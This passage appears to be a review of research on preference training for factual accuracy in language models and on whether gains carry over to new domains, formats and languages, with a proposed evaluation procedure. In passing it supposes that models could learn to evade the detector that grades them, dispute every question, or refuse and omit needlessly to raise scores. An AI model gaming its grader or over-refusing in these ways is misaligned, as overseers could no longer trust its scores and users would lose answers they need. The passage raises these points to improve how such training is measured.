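Yuan and colleagues followed Tian and colleagues' recipe. They ranked biographies of famous people by FActScore and built about 2,700 preference pairs for each of two chat models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They then trained each model with five algorithms:

- DPO.
- RSO, which replaces DPO's sigmoid loss with a hinge loss.
- IPO, which aims to avoid overfitting to the pairs.
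- KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad.
- CPO, which approximates the DPO loss with less memory.

The tests included 44 biographies, 100 open-ended requests, 986 questions with a false premise and 946 short questions. One open-ended request was to explain Hypermarcas, including its industry and key person. One false-premise question was why Einstein had won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, although he won the 1921 prize.

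DPO's benefit on open-ended requests was much smaller than the scores suggest. It reduced wrong claims per answer by 41% in LLaMA-3's biographies (from 5.43 to 3.20), but by only 10% in its open-ended answers (from 11.97 to 10.78). For LLaMA-2, the reductions were 29% in biographies and 4% in open-ended answers. The number of correct claims rose slightly in all four cases, so the models were not simply writing less.

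Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations of model and algorithm. The loss ranged from 0.3 points for LLaMA-3 with KTO to 18.1 points for LLaMA-3 with IPO.

DPO raised LLaMA-2's score on false premises from 23.0% to 36.2%, and the other four algorithms raised it by 11.5 to 21.0 points. But LLaMA-3 started at 82.9% and got worse with every algorithm except IPO. Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance outside the training domain rises only slightly or falls, which fits LLaMA-3's results much better than LLaMA-2's.

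The largest reported drop, 8.47%, matches LLaMA-3's loss with RSO when all four tests, including the biographies, are averaged. On false premises alone, the same model fell from 82.9% to 47.3%, a loss of almost 36 points.

The algorithms that did best on false premises often did worst on short questions. For LLaMA-2, KTO had the largest gain on false premises and the largest loss on short questions, while CPO had the smallest of each. For LLaMA-3, IPO was the only algorithm to gain on false premises, and it lost the most on short questions. Training may therefore have changed how readily the models dispute a question, without making them better at telling sound questions from faulty ones. Every question in the false-premise set has a false premise, so a model that disputed everything would score 100%.

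Each of the two larger sets has nearly 1,000 questions, so sampling error is about 1.5 points, far too small to explain LLaMA-3's 27-point loss with DPO. The 3.2-point gain on open-ended requests is less certain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 2 points. Yuan and colleagues also give only one figure per model and algorithm and don't report the variation between training runs.

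### From general questions to biographies

Gu and colleagues ran nearly the reverse test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics, then asked it for 183 biographies. They graded the biographies only with FActScore, because ANAH-v2, which produced the training labels, had not been trained to judge biographies. The results are averages over five runs.

Mask-DPO raised the FActScore on biographies from 30.29% to 39.39%, a relative gain of 30%, which is almost the same as the 32% gain on general questions. The number of correct claims barely changed on general questions, but in biographies it fell from 16.83 to 12.16 per answer, while wrong claims fell from 31.57 to 15.24.

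Gu and colleagues also applied Tian and colleagues' recipe, which they call FactTune, to the same model. It scored 37.97%, slightly below Mask-DPO, but its biographies averaged 15.93 correct claims and 23.97 wrong ones. They had 8.5 fewer claims than the original model's, and 11% of that reduction was correct claims. Mask-DPO's had 21.0 fewer, and 22% of that reduction was correct claims. FactTune therefore cut claims more selectively, while Mask-DPO reached a higher precision by cutting many more.

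Which model is better depends on how much detail the reader wants. Song and colleagues' F1 formula uses K for the number of supported claims needed for full marks. Applied to these average counts with K set to 26, it gives 0.45 for the original model, 0.46 for Mask-DPO and 0.48 for FactTune. With K set to 12, Mask-DPO scores 0.61 and FactTune 0.57. FactTune has an advantage in this comparison because its training pairs were ranked with FActScore, which was also used to grade the biographies.

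Gu and colleagues point out that Mask-DPO brings the 8B model's precision close to that of Llama-3.1-70B, which scores 40.47%. But the larger model's biographies contain an average of 23.58 correct claims, nearly twice as many as the 8B model's.

### F-DPO on common misconceptions and general instructions

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on 500 TruthfulQA questions with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. When only one option was right, F-DPO raised accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. F-DPO also raised the score from 35.7% to 53.1% on a second measure, which allows several true options. The abstract reports these gains as relative increases of 17% and 49%.

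This result is more independent than the hallucination rates from F-DPO's main experiments, because it is scored against fixed answers rather than by GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the training data. The 8.5-point gain is about 2.7 times its standard error, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The drop with ordinary DPO is small enough to be due to chance.

Two details weaken this result. Scores on the third measure are identical to those on the first for all seven training variants, although the two are supposed to measure different things, which suggests a mistake in scoring or reporting. The gain also appears only when the model chooses among given options. When it wrote its own answers, ROUGE-L, which measures wording shared with the reference answers, fell slightly from 0.315 to 0.306. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious, concise answers. A shorter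 true answer can share fewer words with the reference, so ROUGE-L can't show whether the written answers became more or less truthful.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested all seven models on AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The large gains almost disappeared. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate had fallen from 42.4% to 8.4% on held-out prompts from the training collection, but on AlpacaEval it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24. Rates fell for four models and rose for three, although the researchers describe the reductions as consistent.

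Most of the models started below 5% on AlpacaEval, so there was little left to improve. But the gap between failure rates of 42% on one set of prompts and 2% on another, for the same model and judge, also raises doubts about what the first set measures. F-DPO's gain on the first set may come partly from refusing harmful requests, which would not help with ordinary questions.

### Law and medicine

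A general factuality score can miss the errors that matter most in a specialist field. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,988 questions on Chinese law, in which a cited statute counts as correct only if its name, number and content all match the real one.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini got 0.8% of its citations right and GPT-4o got 16.0%. On a separate 0-to-10 rating of how truthful their legal claims were, they scored 8.9 and 9.3. Judged by that rating alone, both models would seem nearly ready for legal work.

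Hu and colleagues then trained GLM4-9B, whose share of correct citations started at 6.5%. Fine-tuning on about 16,000 legal questions and answers raised it to 26.9%. Three rounds of a DPO variant, with an added fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers, raised it to 38.4%. About two thirds of the gain came before any preference training. Qwen2-7B's share rose from 7.5% to 24.2% after fine-tuning and to 27.4% after the DPO rounds.

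Both the training and the test questions were legal ones, so these gains are in-domain. They show what training within a field can achieve, but they are little evidence of whether a model tuned on biographies would cite statutes more accurately. Hu and colleagues also used the citation measure to select training examples between rounds, which may have inflated the result. However, the measure agreed with the majority verdict of three lawyers on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

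*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests legal models with retrieval and reports refusals separately for prompts with and without the right passage. After DPO, refusals fell when the passage was there and rose when it was missing, two improvements that could have cancelled out in a single refusal rate.

A new field can require a new source of evidence. *G-CARL* (2026), for example, trains a model to explain medical reports to patients. A report may state a blood value without the information needed to check advice about it, so the researchers built a collection of drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The extractor also writes a search query for each claim, and the verifier checks whether the results contradict the claim.

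*MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses clinical guidelines and drug monographs, a medical knowledge graph, and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It requires both a correct answer and an evidence summary in which the retrieved text supports every claim. Both requirements matter in a clinic because a model can name the right drug but cite a study that doesn't exist.

A team that still used Wikipedia as its reference in a new domain could end up measuring gaps in Wikipedia instead of the model's accuracy. FActScore overstated the gain on Tian and colleagues' medical questions.

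### Other languages

A new language can make both the model and the judge less accurate. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers in English were free of hallucination, compared with 24% in low-resource languages, which have little training text. In *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), eight models ranked true claims above false ones 87.0% of the time in English and 82.0% on average in seven other languages (chance would give 50%). Correcting the models' internal states raised the average for the other languages to 85.3%, closing about two thirds of the gap.

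A judge that is five points worse can make a real gain hard to detect, and its errors may also be biased in one direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites a comparison across 19 languages which found existing automatic factuality metrics flawed outside English. Hallucination rate alone can also mislead. In a test in 18 languages that the survey describes, models hallucinated least in Swahili and Yoruba, two of the languages they know least, probably because they so often answered "I don't know".

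The clearest case of gains carrying over comes from translation. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama-2, to translate millions of English news sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. A detector compared the meaning of each translation with its source and flagged the worst mismatches. For each flagged translation, the researchers generated alternatives and used one that passed the detector as the preferred answer.

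Training on these pairs reduced hallucinated translations by 96% on average in the five languages, and by 89% in three languages that the pairs did not include. Nearly all of the gain carried over, but the test was favourable. The task and the kind of source text stayed the same, and the evidence was always in the prompt, so the model needed no new facts. The errors were also much easier to recognise than a wrong birth year, because the translations had little to do with the source.

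The same detector chose the pairs and graded the results, so the model could have learned to produce errors that the detector misses. Native speakers confirmed that 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the flagged German ones contained severe errors. This suggests that the detector's flags were mostly correct before training, but it doesn't measure how many bad translations go unflagged afterwards.

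### What a decoding method must have retuned

Context-aware decoding (CAD) doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase the model's ability to answer short questions. It can still fail in a new domain, because the right settings depend on the documents and questions.

Lee and colleagues' tests showed that the best contrast strength α depends on how often the retrieved text conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose a team moves the same model from a price list, where 60% of questions involve a conflict, to an encyclopedia, where 10% do. If the gains and losses match the averages from those tests, an α of 1 would gain 3.8 points overall on the price list but lose 1.1 on the encyclopedia. An α of 0.5 would gain 3.5 points on the price list and 0.5 on the encyclopedia.

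Methods that use a detector or a fixed rule need a different check. Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues' attention-based detector, was much less accurate on short windows of text than on marked spans, so a team should test it on short windows from its own documents. Accept-or-Repair relies on exact wording, so in medicine it would reject "paracetamol" if the passage used "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. A list of synonyms would fix this, but someone has to write one for each field.

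Retuning requires labelled questions from the new domain, and detecting small differences requires many of them. If two settings give different results on 12% of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(0.12/n), where n is the number of questions. With 300 questions, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a 2-point advantage could easily be due to chance. With 1,200 questions, it is 1 point. A team with only a few hundred labelled questions would do better to keep a weak contrast than to search for the best α.

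### A test procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for a team that wants to use a tuned model or decoder in a new domain:

1. Change one thing at a time where possible. A legal test with short answers changes both the field and the format for a model trained on biographies. Adding long legal answers and short questions about people would help to trace the cause of a drop.

2. Run the original model on the same test, and compare its results with those of the tuned model. The difference between the old and new domains is a poor substitute. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give an example from summarisation, where they measured quality and not factuality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit posts and tested it on news. Adding KTO to ordinary fine-tuning raised the news win rate against reference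 summaries from 36.1% to 51.1%. The gap between Reddit and news still widened from 23.5 to 30.0 points, because the Reddit summaries improved even more.

3. Use a judge that had no part in building the training pairs or the reward, and give it documents from the new field. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that neither simple rules nor a language model alone can reliably assess the facts in a long answer. Have specialists check about 100 answers, with equal numbers from before and after training, since a judge's bias can change with the text it grades.

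4. Report correct and wrong claims per prompt alongside precision, and count a refusal as zero claims. This would reveal a loss like the one in Mask-DPO's biographies. Counts don't show whether an answer covers the essentials. Li and colleagues define ideal recall as the share of all the relevant, correct facts that a good answer should contain. Nobody can list all of these for an open question, but a specialist can write down the five or ten that no answer should omit.

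5. Ask short questions twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to guess. Suppose the original model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. The tuned model, allowed to abstain, gets 32 right and 18 wrong. If it gets 40 right when it has to guess, it recalls as much as before and has learned when to hold back. With 50 right it recalls more, and with 33 it has lost knowledge that abstention would have hidden.

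6. Include questions with false premises, each paired with a nearly identical question whose premise is true. For example, "Why did Einstein win the 1922 prize?" would go with the same question about 1921. A model gets credit for a pair only if it disputes the first question and answers the second, so disputing everything earns nothing.

7. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and report the spread. Chaduvula and colleagues did this only for their smallest model, and only on prompts like those in training. Suppose the original model scores 71% in the new domain and three trained versions score 70%, 73% and 76%. The average gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, and a team that had trained only the third version would have reported a gain of 5.

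## Why gains shrink in new domains, and which training data helps

Yuan and colleagues found that training on biography pairs made long answers on other subjects slightly more accurate but made most answers to short questions worse. They propose two possible causes. Under-alignment means that training barely changes how the model answers in the new domain, which calls for training that teaches factual accuracy more clearly. Over-alignment means that the model changes in the wrong way because it has learned to favour some feature of the training pairs unrelated to truth, such as vague praise. This calls for removing such features from the pairs.

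### Counting the tokens that changed

To find out which cause was responsible, Yuan and colleagues generated a response with the tuned model, then ran the original model on the same text and recorded its predictions at each position. They call a token shifted if its rank differs between the two models. For example, if the tuned model's first choice after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" is Paris, but the original model ranks Boston first and Paris second, then Paris is a shifted token.

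Shifted tokens were about a third as common in open-ended answers as in biographies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that under-alignment is the main cause of the poor results in new domains.

That result fits the small gain on open-ended requests, but it doesn't explain the losses elsewhere. The test covered only LLaMA-2, and only biographies and open-ended answers. The largest fall was LLaMA-3's loss of almost 36 points on false-premise questions, which seems too large for a model that had barely changed.

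The count also gives every token equal weight, even though a single shifted token can reverse the result. For example, a model asked why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize will probably accept the premise if its answer begins "Einstein won", but will dispute it if the answer begins "Einstein did not".

Another of their experiments points towards over-alignment. They trained LLaMA-2 on increasing numbers of biography pairs. Its scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, while its accuracy on short questions fell sharply. If the model had learned too little, more pairs should have helped. Pairs with a wider gap in FActScore did not reliably help either. Outside the training domain, pairs with a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 gave better results than pairs with a larger one.

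So under-alignment probably explains the weak gains on long answers, and over-alignment probably explains much of the damage in other formats. Counting the tokens in LLaMA-3's answers to false-premise questions would have tested this directly.

### Pairs about single facts

Yuan and colleagues suspect that a pair of whole biographies doesn't tell the model which fact was wrong. Their remedy adds atomic preferences, which are pairs about one fact each:

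1. ChatGPT splits the responses in each biography pair into single facts.
2. The model judges each fact true or false several times, at a temperature of 1.
3. If its verdicts are all right or all wrong, the researchers drop the fact. If they are mixed, a right verdict and a wrong one become a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs together with the biography pairs.

For example, if the model labels "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" true in 13 of 20 attempts, "true" becomes the preferred answer and "false" the rejected one. Selecting facts this way limits training to knowledge that the model partly has, which preference training can strengthen.

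Yuan and colleagues built 2,063 atomic pairs for each of their two models and report an average improvement of 3.45%. In their detailed results, the average gain is 4.1 points over training on biography pairs alone and 3.4 points over the untuned models. For LLaMA-3, the gain over the untuned model is only 1.0 point, so the atomic pairs mostly reversed the loss caused by the biography pairs. With DPO and one other algorithm, LLaMA-3 still scored below the untuned model.

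As a control, they tried pairs made from trivia questions about the same famous people, again using facts the model only sometimes got right. The table shows LLaMA-3's scores in per cent, averaged over the five training algorithms.

| Training | Biographies | Open-ended requests | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biography pairs | 88.4 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 67.7 |
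| Biography and trivia pairs | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 80.2 |
| Biography and atomic pairs | 87.7 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 76.6 |

(A few of the underlying scores repeat other entries exactly, including the claim counts, and are probably copying errors. They are too few to change the pattern.)

Each kind of extra pair helped most with the format it resembled. Trivia pairs helped with short questions, and true-or-false pairs helped with questions that contain a false premise. Neither helped with open-ended requests, where adding atomic pairs lowered LLaMA-3's score under all five algorithms. The extra pairs seem to have helped more by covering formats missing from the biography pairs than by correcting under-alignment. The gain on false-premise questions may also be partly because the model became more likely to dispute any question.

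For LLaMA-2, by contrast, atomic pairs improved open-ended answers by 2.4 points on average but lowered the false-premise score under three of the five algorithms.

### More topics or more questions

With a fixed budget for training data, a team has to choose between covering more topics and asking more questions about each one. Gu and colleagues tested this trade-off with Mask-DPO by training on different parts of their dataset, which has three questions on each of 2,682 topics.

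| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Correct sentences in test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.04% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.03% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.56% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.03% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.53% |

With a third of the data, spreading the questions over all the topics scored 4.0 points higher than concentrating them on a third of the topics. With two thirds of the data, the advantage was 1.5 points. Adding more questions on the same topics also raised the score substantially, from 69.03% to 77.53%, so the advice is to cover many topics first and then add questions on each.

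ANAH-v2 produced all of these scores and also labelled the training sentences. This matters less than usual because every row has the same bias. But the experiment only covers new topics in a familiar format, so it can't show whether training on more topics would prevent losses on short or false-premise questions.

### Do corrections spread between related topics?

Gu and colleagues explain the value of breadth with a hypothesis about how models store knowledge. They picture a graph in which each topic is a node, and suggest that models hallucinate when they blur two nodes together. A model writing about Yo-Yo Ma might slip into facts about another cellist. If D(u, v) is the distance between topics u and v inside the model, they propose that

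$$\frac{1}{D(u,v)} \;\propto\; P(\text{an answer about } u \text{ slips into facts about } v)$$

Training on Ma would then make the model less likely to mistake Ma for a nearby musician, or a nearby musician for Ma, so its answers about those musicians should improve without any training on them. Training on more topics would cover more of the graph.

If the hypothesis is right, training on topics close to the test topics should help more than training on distant ones. To check, Gu and colleagues represented every topic as a vector, divided the training topics into a near group and a far group, and trained a separate model on each group. They measured distance using vectors from the trained model, another model, and an OpenAI embedding model. They also tried a random split. The table shows the percentage of correct sentences.

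| Trained model | Source of the distances | Far group | Near group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own vectors | 68.94 | 73.43 | 4.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-7B's vectors | 68.97 | 69.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenAI's vectors | 71.32 | 72.17 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random split | 70.60 | 71.11 | 0.51 |
| InternLM2-7B | Its own vectors | 64.99 | 67.42 | 2.43 |
| InternLM2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B's vectors | 64.32 | 64.97 | 0.65 |
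| InternLM2-7B | OpenAI's vectors | 65.59 | 66.84 | 1.25 |
| InternLM2-7B | Random split | 64.78 | 65.55 | 0.77 |

(The paper prints the difference for Llama's random split as 0.56, but the two scores are 0.51 apart.)

For both models, distance mattered most when it was calculated from the model's own vectors. The other six differences are all below 1.3 points, so the 4.49-point difference is probably not due to chance, although the noise is hard to judge from only one random split per model.

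It is less clear that the near group helped by preventing mix-ups. Llama wrote 83 fewer incorrect sentences when trained on its near group than when trained on the far group, but also 68 fewer correct ones. InternLM2 wrote 45 fewer incorrect and 37 fewer correct. If the near group had prevented mix-ups, we would expect correct sentences to replace incorrect ones. The counts are noisy, since training Llama on two different random groups gave results that differed by 112 correct sentences. But they fit the explanation that the models say less about topics like those they trained on at least as well as the explanation that they confuse those topics less.

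Gu and colleagues' other test extends their best-of-16 comparison to as many as 256 answers. With one answer, the original Llama scored 47.79% and the trained version 70.67%. With the best of 256, they scored 80.98% and 94.09%. Earlier work on mathematics found that such gaps close as the number of samples grows, which suggests that training in that domain only made existing good answers more likely. Because a gap remained at 256 answers, Gu and colleagues argue that factuality training changes the model's knowledge.

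The gap narrowed from 22.9 points to 13.1, but reweighting alone can keep a gap open at 256 samples. For example, if training raises the probability of a fully correct answer from 0.002 to 0.02 without adding knowledge, the chance that at least one of 256 samples is fully correct rises from 40% to 99%.

The scoring is another reason for doubt, because ANAH-v2 again both selected and graded the answers, and its score favours short, safe ones. Having people check the selected answers and count the correct facts would be a much stronger test.

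### A general habit of leaving things out

A simpler explanation is that training teaches the model to omit, hedge or decline to state claims it is unsure of. This habit could carry over even to unrelated subjects, as long as the model has some sense of its own uncertainty about them. It would also help explain why long answers improve more reliably than short ones. A biography can omit a doubtful birthplace and still be useful, but a model asked only for the birthplace must guess or abstain, and a test that measures only accuracy counts abstaining as an error.

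Mask-DPO roughly halved the incorrect claims in Gu and colleagues' biographies but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones, which fits this account. The abstention after training with Binary RAR, the contradiction-based reward, fits too, because the model recalled no more than before when told to guess.

*Only Say What You Know* provides the most direct evidence that models can improve in a new domain just by leaving claims out. It trains models to build their answers from the reasoning steps they label reliable. The training prompts came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. GPT-5 checked the revised answers used for training and found that 96% contained nothing beyond the model's original reasoning and answer. The models also improved on biographies, where VeriScore F1 rose from 48.2 to 61.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.5 to 54.7 for Qwen3-14B. Removing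 unsupported claims raises F1, so neither model needed to recall anything new to improve.

The gains also held when the prompt contained retrieved documents. Llama's average score on biographies and one other test rose from 75.2 to 84.8. A baseline that instead trained Llama to refuse whole questions lowered its average over five tests from 61.5 to 24.2, so abstaining is useful only if the model applies it to individual claims.

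Making claims vaguer has a similar effect. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions so that they covered more and more of the model's possible answers. "Born in 1955" might become "born in the 1950s". Average accuracy generally rose as the claims became less specific. A factuality score that ignores detail would reward this in any domain.

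Shorter content explains only part of the gain, however, because the choice of claims to omit also matters. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B models trained on one kind of text, such as biographies, plots or medical answers, became more factual on the others too, though training on the target domain worked better. As a control, the researchers removed claims from the training texts at random. Models trained on those texts were more factual than the baselines, but less factual than models trained on texts from which the researchers had removed claims selected as doubtful.

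Which training data helps depends on what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on different shares of familiar claims, using UnknownBench, a test of whether models refuse questions they can't answer. The model trained only on familiar claims had the highest F1 for refusals on all three parts, at 70.4, 74.1 and 71.9, but it also needlessly refused more questions than the baselines did. On two parts, the models whose training claims were half familiar or all unfamiliar refused no more unanswerable questions than the baselines, and their refusals were less selective. These results are another reason to build training data from the model's own answers.

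Studies disagree about how far a habit of abstaining travels:

- *UniKnow* (2025) reports that training reduced wrong answers through abstention while accuracy stayed about the same. The effect carried over to multi-step and biomedical questions outside the training data, except for Qwen 2.5.
- *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that taught a 3B Qwen2.5 model to refuse unanswerable questions and say what was missing. Refusals improved across eight domains, and accuracy on answerable questions stayed similar overall, with modest drops in some safety-sensitive areas.
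- *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found much weaker transfer from questions about time. Fine-tuning on the easier questions gave a 1.5B and a 7B model some ability to abstain elsewhere, and fine-tuning on the harder ones helped only the 7B model. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

The training data may explain the difference. A model trained only on questions about dates can learn to abstain when the dates in a question look odd, which doesn't help with chemistry questions. That would be another case of over-alignment, this time affecting abstention.

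After DPO on biographies, Yuan and colleagues' models made slightly more correct claims in open-ended answers as well as fewer incorrect ones. A model that had only learned to say less would not make more correct claims, so omission also can't explain the whole gain. Most of the gain in new domains probably comes from more selective answers, and a smaller part from choosing the right fact more often. Corrections may also spread between related topics, but Gu and colleagues' experiments don't separate this from selective omission within a type of topic.

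### Training data from the new domain

If a gain doesn't carry over to a new domain, a team can train on prompts from that domain. Karouzos and colleagues studied this for summary quality and answer helpfulness, so their results apply to factuality only by analogy. They compared five training objectives on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from fixed data, while PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning, in this study with a learned reward model.

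Their remedy, pseudo-labelling, needs no human preferences from the new domain. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers prompts from that domain. Its answer becomes the preferred response, and the dataset's original answer becomes the rejected one. The table shows how often a judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to the reference summaries. Training used Reddit posts except in the rows that mention news.

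| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
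| The same, then DPO on the teacher's news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

DPO and GRPO score almost the same on news, although GRPO has a much smaller gap between its Reddit and news results. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the smaller gap that DPO over-specialises and that GRPO prevents this. But GRPO's gap is small because it gained far less on Reddit, which doesn't help someone who wants news summaries.

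The training data made a much larger difference than the objective. Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts, to separate the effect of its skill from that of the domain. DPO on those pairs raised the news score from 58.1% to 62.9%, while DPO on the teacher's news pairs raised it to 78.5%, so most of the benefit came from the domain. Training on a tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as training on all of it, scoring 77.1% with DPO and 83.7% with fine-tuning alone.

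Training order also mattered. Fine-tuning on news and then Reddit gave a news score of 56.4%, compared with 35.2% for the reverse order.

These win rates probably overstate the benefit of pseudo-labelling. Its pairs train the model to prefer the teacher's style to that of the reference summaries, and the judge then compares the model's summaries with reference summaries. The trained model also became repetitive. About 10% of its summaries followed one template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The judge did not penalise this, because each summary read well on its own.

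A general judge missed another problem in the helpfulness task, where models trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking ones. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roast turkey, one model discussed smoke, dripping fat and oven fires. The general judge found almost no loss from the change of subject, but a judge told to consider what suits a cooking forum scored models trained only on engineering three to four points lower. It scored the model trained with DPO on the teacher's cooking answers 3.5 points higher.

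Copying a teacher model carries an extra risk for factuality. Karouzos and colleagues warn that the student inherits the teacher's hallucinations, and even a correct teacher will state facts that the student hasn't learned. In the FLAME experiments, a model trained to prefer unfamiliar facts hallucinated more. A safer method would keep the new domain's prompts but sample both answers from the model being trained and rank them against that domain's documents. The prompts should cover many topics and every format that users will need, including short questions and questions with false premises. The number of prompts needed is an open question, because a model may need far more examples to learn which of its legal or medical claims are reliable than to learn a summary style.
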